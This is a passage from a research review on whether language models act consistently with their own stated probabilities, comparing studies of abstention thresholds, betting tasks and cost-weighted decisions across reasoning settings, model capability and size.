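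Models can follow a confidence threshold when a prompt gives them one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, to choose an answer, rate their confidence, and give the answer only if the rating exceeded a stated threshold. As the researchers varied the threshold, the models used their confidence to decide when to abstain. Wang and colleagues' models had the harder task of working out for themselves that a penalty of 10 calls for at least 91% confidence, and they may have failed at that step. Adding the threshold to the penalty prompt would test this, though a model that then abstained correctly might only be comparing two numbers, as instructed.

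The wording of the prompt may also affect the direction of the departure. The coding-contract prompt urged models to decline when they weren't confident. In another part of their study, Kumaran and colleagues let models abstain freely, with the advice "It's better to be safe than sorry." When Kumaran removed a cautionary sentence from a similar prompt in a later study, models generally abstained less. Llama 3.1 70B, however, abstained on only 4% of questions when given the advice to be safe. Both the instructions and how readily a model answers seem to matter, so these experiments don't show that models are generally cautious or bold.

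### What the stated number may measure

All these explanations assume that a stated probability is an estimate, however noisy, of how likely something is. But Kumaran (June 2026) found that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will give its answer to a user than of whether the answer is right. Concordance was on average 0.16 higher for giving the answer, across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence scale. Stated confidence may therefore partly express a readiness to commit to the answer.

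The model's stated confidence appears to be linked to its decision to abstain. The second prompt showed the model its answer but not its confidence rating, so it couldn't copy the rating into its decision. In Gemma 4, the internal state just after answering, before any mention of abstaining, predicted the later decision with a concordance of about 0.94, compared with 0.66 for whether the answer was correct. Shifting the model's internal state along a direction associated with stated confidence also changed how often it abstained.

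The difference of 0.16 is partly to be expected, however. If a model gives every answer it rates above 70% and withholds the rest, its stated confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, even if it predicts correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore also tested the part of stated confidence that did not track the evidence for the answer. In the models that did not reason first, this part had a median concordance of 0.64 with abstention and 0.49 with correctness.

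A persistent mistake could produce the same result. If a model overrated its answers on familiar subjects, it would state high confidence in them and give them to the user, even though they were no more likely to be right than its other answers. The excess confidence would predict the model's decisions but not its accuracy, as Kumaran found, yet the stated confidence would still match the estimate the model acted on. The experiment therefore supports a connection between confidence and commitment more strongly than any account of what the stated confidence represents.

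Kumaran's result doesn't establish agreement at given odds under either interpretation. Suppose a model states 60%, 70%, 80% and 95% for four answers, and gives the user only the last two. Its confidence perfectly separates the answers it gives from those it withholds. But if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the break-even probability is 50%, and the model should have given all four. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many, the break-even probability is 90%, and the model should have given only the last. Kumaran's prompts set no such penalties, and the share of answers that models withheld ranged from 4% to 83%. Repeating the second stage with 1 point for a right answer and penalties of 1, 4 and 9 points for a wrong one would test agreement directly, because the lowest confidence at which a model answers should then rise from 50% to 80% to 90%.

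## Whether reasoning first or a stronger model narrows the gap

Newer language models are usually more capable and tend to reason for longer before answering. If a new model's bets match its stated probabilities better, either change could be responsible. Experiments that run the same model at two reasoning settings suggest that reasoning helps a lot when the hard part is working out what a probability implies at given odds. But reasoning can also cause disagreement, because a model that reasons about the same case twice may reach different conclusions. There is less evidence on the effect of capability, and some of it conflicts.

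### Reasoning once or twice

Smolin and Wilder's experiment with repeated reasoning had two parts. In the first, they took 30 cases from each domain and asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 an open question about each, such as how likely a patient was to have kidney disease. The prompt asked for written reasoning but not a number. They collected five reasoning texts per case and, after each text, asked for a probability five separate times, which gave 750 stated probabilities per model and domain.

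Probabilities that follow the same text vary only because of what the model writes next. Those that follow different texts can also vary because of the texts. If *B* is the variance between texts and *W* is the variance among answers to the same text, the share that the texts explain is

*B*/(*B* + *W*).

This share was usually about 0.5. Some of the remaining variation probably arose because the probability prompt calls for more reasoning before the number.

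The second part is the test described earlier, in which probabilities and decisions generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning. They were usually still informative about each other when they followed different reasoning texts, so the models' views of a case did not depend entirely on one line of reasoning.

Reasoning separately before each answer can therefore make a model give two answers that disagree when they would otherwise agree. In the earlier example of a model whose estimates scatter around 40%, the stated probability and the estimate behind the bet fell on different sides of the 33.3% break-even point about 32% of the time. If the model gives both answers after the same reasoning text, and that text explains half of the variance in its estimates, the estimates have a correlation of 0.5 and the disagreement falls to about 23%. In both cases, the model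 bets rationally on its current estimate.

This experiment compares shared reasoning with separate reasoning, but doesn't test a model without reasoning. It may also overstate the benefit of sharing a text, because a model could have written "about 15%" in its first text and then copied that figure into both later answers.

### The same model with more and less reasoning

To isolate the effect of reasoning, an experimenter has to keep the model, the evidence and the payoffs fixed. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with decisions that have the same structure as bets. (This is a separate paper from the drone-navigation study by Sun, Min and colleagues.)

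Each prompt gives the model a table of past samples, each with an outcome and up to five yes-or-no features, followed by a new sample without an outcome. In one conversation, the model states the probability that the new sample's outcome is positive. In others, it decides whether to label the sample positive, given a penalty for each kind of mistake. If the penalty is 7 for a false positive and 3 for a false negative, the break-even probability is 70%. Nine pairs of penalties give break-even probabilities from 10% to 90%. The prompts allow only a one-line answer, so any reasoning has to happen beforehand in the model's thinking mode.

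For GPT-5.5, they report how often the decision was the one that the stated probability recommended.

| What GPT-5.5 sees when it decides | Agreement without thinking | Agreement with medium thinking |
|---|---|---|
| The table, in a separate conversation | 87.0% | 98.4% |
| The table and the probability it stated | 89.9% | 99.8% |
| Only the probability it stated | 87.7% | 100% |

Agreement of 87% is only about nine points higher than a model would score by ignoring the costs and choosing the positive label whenever its probability was above 50%. That baseline of about 78% assumes that the model's stated probabilities were spread as evenly as the true ones.

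In the last row of the table, GPT-5.5 was given only its own stated probability, so it had no evidence from which to form a second estimate. Without thinking, it still made the wrong choice 12% of the time. Most of its disagreement therefore seems to come from failing to combine a probability with the costs, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the model didn't fully accept the number they supplied. Medium thinking eliminated this error. The 1.6% disagreement that remained in separate conversations probably reflects small differences between the estimate GPT-5.5 stated and the one it acted on.

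With medium thinking, GPT-5.5 also never made a set of choices that no single probability could explain. As the break-even probability rises from 10% to 90%, a consistent model should switch from the positive label to the negative one at most once. Without thinking, GPT-5.5 broke this rule in 10–18% of cases, depending on the number of features.

Sun and colleagues compared reasoning settings in seven other models, but reported only how much the disagreements add to the expected loss. They take the true expected loss from the model's choice and subtract the true expected loss from the choice that would be best if its stated probability were correct. The table gives the average difference as a percentage of the largest possible loss.

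| Model (settings compared) | 3 features, less reasoning | 3 features, more reasoning | 5 features, less reasoning | 5 features, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini (none, medium) | 5.1 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (minimal, high) | 3.5 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (minimal, high) | 2.3 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (none, medium) | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
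| Claude Haiku 4.5 (none, high) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (none, high) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (minimal, high) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (low, high) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Reasoning removed most of the loss in the four models that had large losses. The other four had little room to improve, and the two Claude models did slightly worse with reasoning when there were five features.

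A low figure doesn't guarantee agreement, because helpful and harmful disagreements cancel out. Suppose the true probability is 60%, the model states 75%, and the break-even probability is 70%. If the model chooses the negative label, it contradicts its stated probability but makes the better choice, which counts as a negative loss. Gemini 3.5 Flash's −1.0 means that its choices were better on average than the ones its stated probabilities implied, so some of its choices must have contradicted those probabilities.

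Reasoning changed GPT-5.5's choices much more than it changed the model's stated probabilities. The loss from inaccurate probabilities fell from 0.7% to 0.5% with three features and rose from 1.5% to 1.7% with five.

These results are the best evidence that reasoning narrows the gap, but the task suits reasoning unusually well. A model can find the probability by counting rows in the table, so two attempts should give the same answer. There is no such method for finding the probability that a player in a Werewolf game is lying, so a second attempt may well give a different answer. The task also has no option to decline and no mention of a bet, so it can't test whether reasoning reduces a reluctance to gamble. None of the betting experiments tested the same model on the same bets at different reasoning settings.

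### Reasoning about patients

The benefit of reasoning is less clear in the sufficiency test by Yamin and colleagues. Adding GPT-5's diagnosis to its stated probability reduced prediction error by an average of 6.15% at minimal reasoning effort (95% interval −1.2% to 13.5%) and 4.89% at high effort (1.3% to 8.5%). A smaller reduction is better in this test, but the high-effort interval lies entirely within the minimal-effort one.

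The small drop in the average comes entirely from heart disease, since the figure rose slightly in the other three tasks. The other measure, the mutual information between diagnosis and outcome, rose for diabetes but fell in the other three tasks. Neither measure establishes that more reasoning helped.

In the follow-up, Yamin and colleagues found a pattern similar to GPT-5.5's. The table shows how often GPT-5's diagnosis matched the one implied by its stated probability and the fitted costs.

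| GPT-5's reasoning effort | Diagnosis from the patient's details alone | Stated probability added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| High | 74.6% | 100% |

High effort produced perfect consistency when the probability was in the prompt, but less consistency than minimal effort when it wasn't. We would expect this if reasoning helps a model use a probability but doesn't ensure that it arrives at the same one twice. However, the first column is hard to interpret because frequent deferrals can inflate its values.

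Kumaran found the same link between stated confidence and abstention in four models that reason before answering as in four that don't. But the reasoning models had an advantage, because their earlier reasoning was included in their context when they chose whether to give the answer.

Two other studies found that reasoning makes choices more decisive. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), eight models gathered information and then made a final choice. With extended reasoning, that choice more closely matched the beliefs researchers inferred from the models' behaviour, though the models did not state those beliefs as probabilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that small models' choices between gambles were generally less random when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering (chain of thought). The effect on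 their risk aversion was mixed.

More predictable choices are not necessarily more faithful to a belief. In the same study, all four models tested with chain of thought became more sensitive to the order of the options. If a model favours whichever option comes first, its choices may be very stable and still have little to do with its stated probability. Option order could also affect betting experiments. Smolin and Wilder's bet prompt lists "Accept the bet" as option A, and swapping the two options would show whether the order matters.

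### Telling a model to answer briefly

Pal and colleagues tested the opposite of reasoning first, instructing models to "answer succinctly, without any extended step by step reasoning." They used this instruction only in their experiment on user challenges, where it raised the correlation between sampled confidence and keeping an answer by an average of 0.10.

The results behind that average vary widely. The correlation rose by 0.24 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.08 for Llama 3.1 8B, and fell by 0.03 for Mistral Small. All of the average gain came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the other three datasets, the correlation fell by about 0.02. Each correlation is computed from only ten groups of questions, so large changes are likely to occur by chance.

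Pal and colleagues also told the models more directly to stick to beliefs they were confident in and be flexible about the rest. This raised the correlation by 0.12 with sampled confidence and by 0.06 with logit confidence. Asking for brevity, which had nothing to do with confidence, raised it by almost as much.

These results provide little evidence about bets, because a model facing a user's challenge has to resist or accept social pressure and has no odds to work with. Reasoning helped GPT-5.5 mainly by getting it to apply the costs correctly, and a user's challenge includes no costs to apply.

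### Do more capable models agree more?

Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models' decisions generally fit their probabilities better. They measured capability with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models.

Pal and colleagues found no such clear trend in their seven models. They correlated the models' betting consistency with their forecasting performance, which is the average squared error of their probabilities (the Brier score), and with their calibration. They computed both measures on 127 other Metaculus questions with known outcomes. A positive correlation means that models that forecast better, or were better calibrated, placed bets closer to their own optimum.

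| Confidence measure and betting goal | Correlation with forecasting performance | Correlation with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability, linear utility | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Stated probability, log utility | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Logit confidence, linear utility | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Logit confidence, log utility | 0.64 | −0.25 |

Seven models are too few to tell these numbers apart. For seven models without ties, the rank correlation is

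1 − *S*/56,

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. Suppose six models have the same order on both measures, but the best forecaster is the least consistent bettor. Its ranks differ by 6 and everyone else's differ by 1, so *S* is 36 + 6 = 42 and the correlation is 0.25. One unusual model has reduced it from 1. With seven models, a correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the eight does. A measured 0.64 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly −0.2 to 0.9.

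Another problem is that these correlations measure consistency by the average distance from the optimal bet, ignoring whether the model chose the right side. Under log utility, that distance tends to be small when a model's probabilities are close to the market price. At a price of 45.4 cents, a model that states 44% should bet $3 on No, so a $10 bet on Yes is only $13 away despite being on the wrong side. A model that states 10% should bet $78 on No, so a $20 bet on No is $58 away despite being on the right side. Good forecasters probably stay closer to the crowd's forecast than bad ones, so the correlation could be positive even if good forecasters were no better at acting on their probabilities.

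The weak correlations with calibration are less surprising, since a model can act consistently on probabilities that are badly wrong.

The difference between the two betting tasks may also matter. In Pal and colleagues' task, a more capable model might learn more from the market price and revise its estimate further, which would make it look less consistent with its earlier forecast. Smolin and Wilder's bets came with no new information. Their models also range from a small Gemma to a GPT-5.6 model, which makes a trend easier to see.

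Even so, Smolin and Wilder's trend doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because their nine models, from a handful of developers, also differ in age, training and size. All nine wrote out their reasoning before answering, but the newer ones have probably had more training in reasoning.

Sun and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of models with reasoning held low. At minimal effort with three features, losses from disagreements were 2.3% of the largest possible loss for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.1% for its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both figures were zero at high effort, so the newer model did better only when there was little reasoning. But Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model in Anthropic's range, lost 0.3% without thinking, while GPT-5.5 lost 2.2%. General capability doesn't seem to determine how well a model uses a probability without thinking first.

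Better forecasting doesn't always improve agreement, either. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for accurate probabilities and no feedback on its decisions. Its probabilities improved in all three tasks. When they asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, agreement rose by about 10 percentage points on the tables of samples, but fell by 16 points on weather warnings and 4 points on clinical notes. The likely reason is that training changed the stated probabilities and the decisions didn't change with them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across models because Sun and colleagues compared the same model before and after training.

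### Size and capability

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Larger models are often more capable, but a recent small model can outperform an older large one. Companies such as OpenAI also generally don't publish the size of their main models. A trend across a capability index therefore doesn't show how results change with size.

Direct evidence on size is sparse. Pal and colleagues note that Mistral Small is much larger than Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B but did not clearly beat them when users challenged its answers. With sampled confidence, its rank correlation was the highest of the three (0.68, against 0.59 and 0.57), but with logit confidence it was 0.42, compared with 0.76 for Gemma. The three models come from different developers, so they differ in more than size.

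*StartLux-Decision* (2026) compares models of different sizes within one family, with reasoning turned off. The test asks separately about each possible answer to a question with exactly one right answer, so the probabilities should add up to 1. The sum missed 1 by an average of 0.25 for the 0.8-billion-parameter model and 0.04 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Coherence clearly increased with size in this test, but coherent probabilities can still be a poor guide to bets. Smolin and Wilder come closer to testing how size affects agreement, using Gemma 3 at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, but they discuss these three models only as part of the wider trend.

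The newest models in experiments comparing stated probabilities with bets are GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, which Smolin and Wilder tested. None of these experiments includes a model released since September 2026, so it is unknown whether the upward trend has continued.
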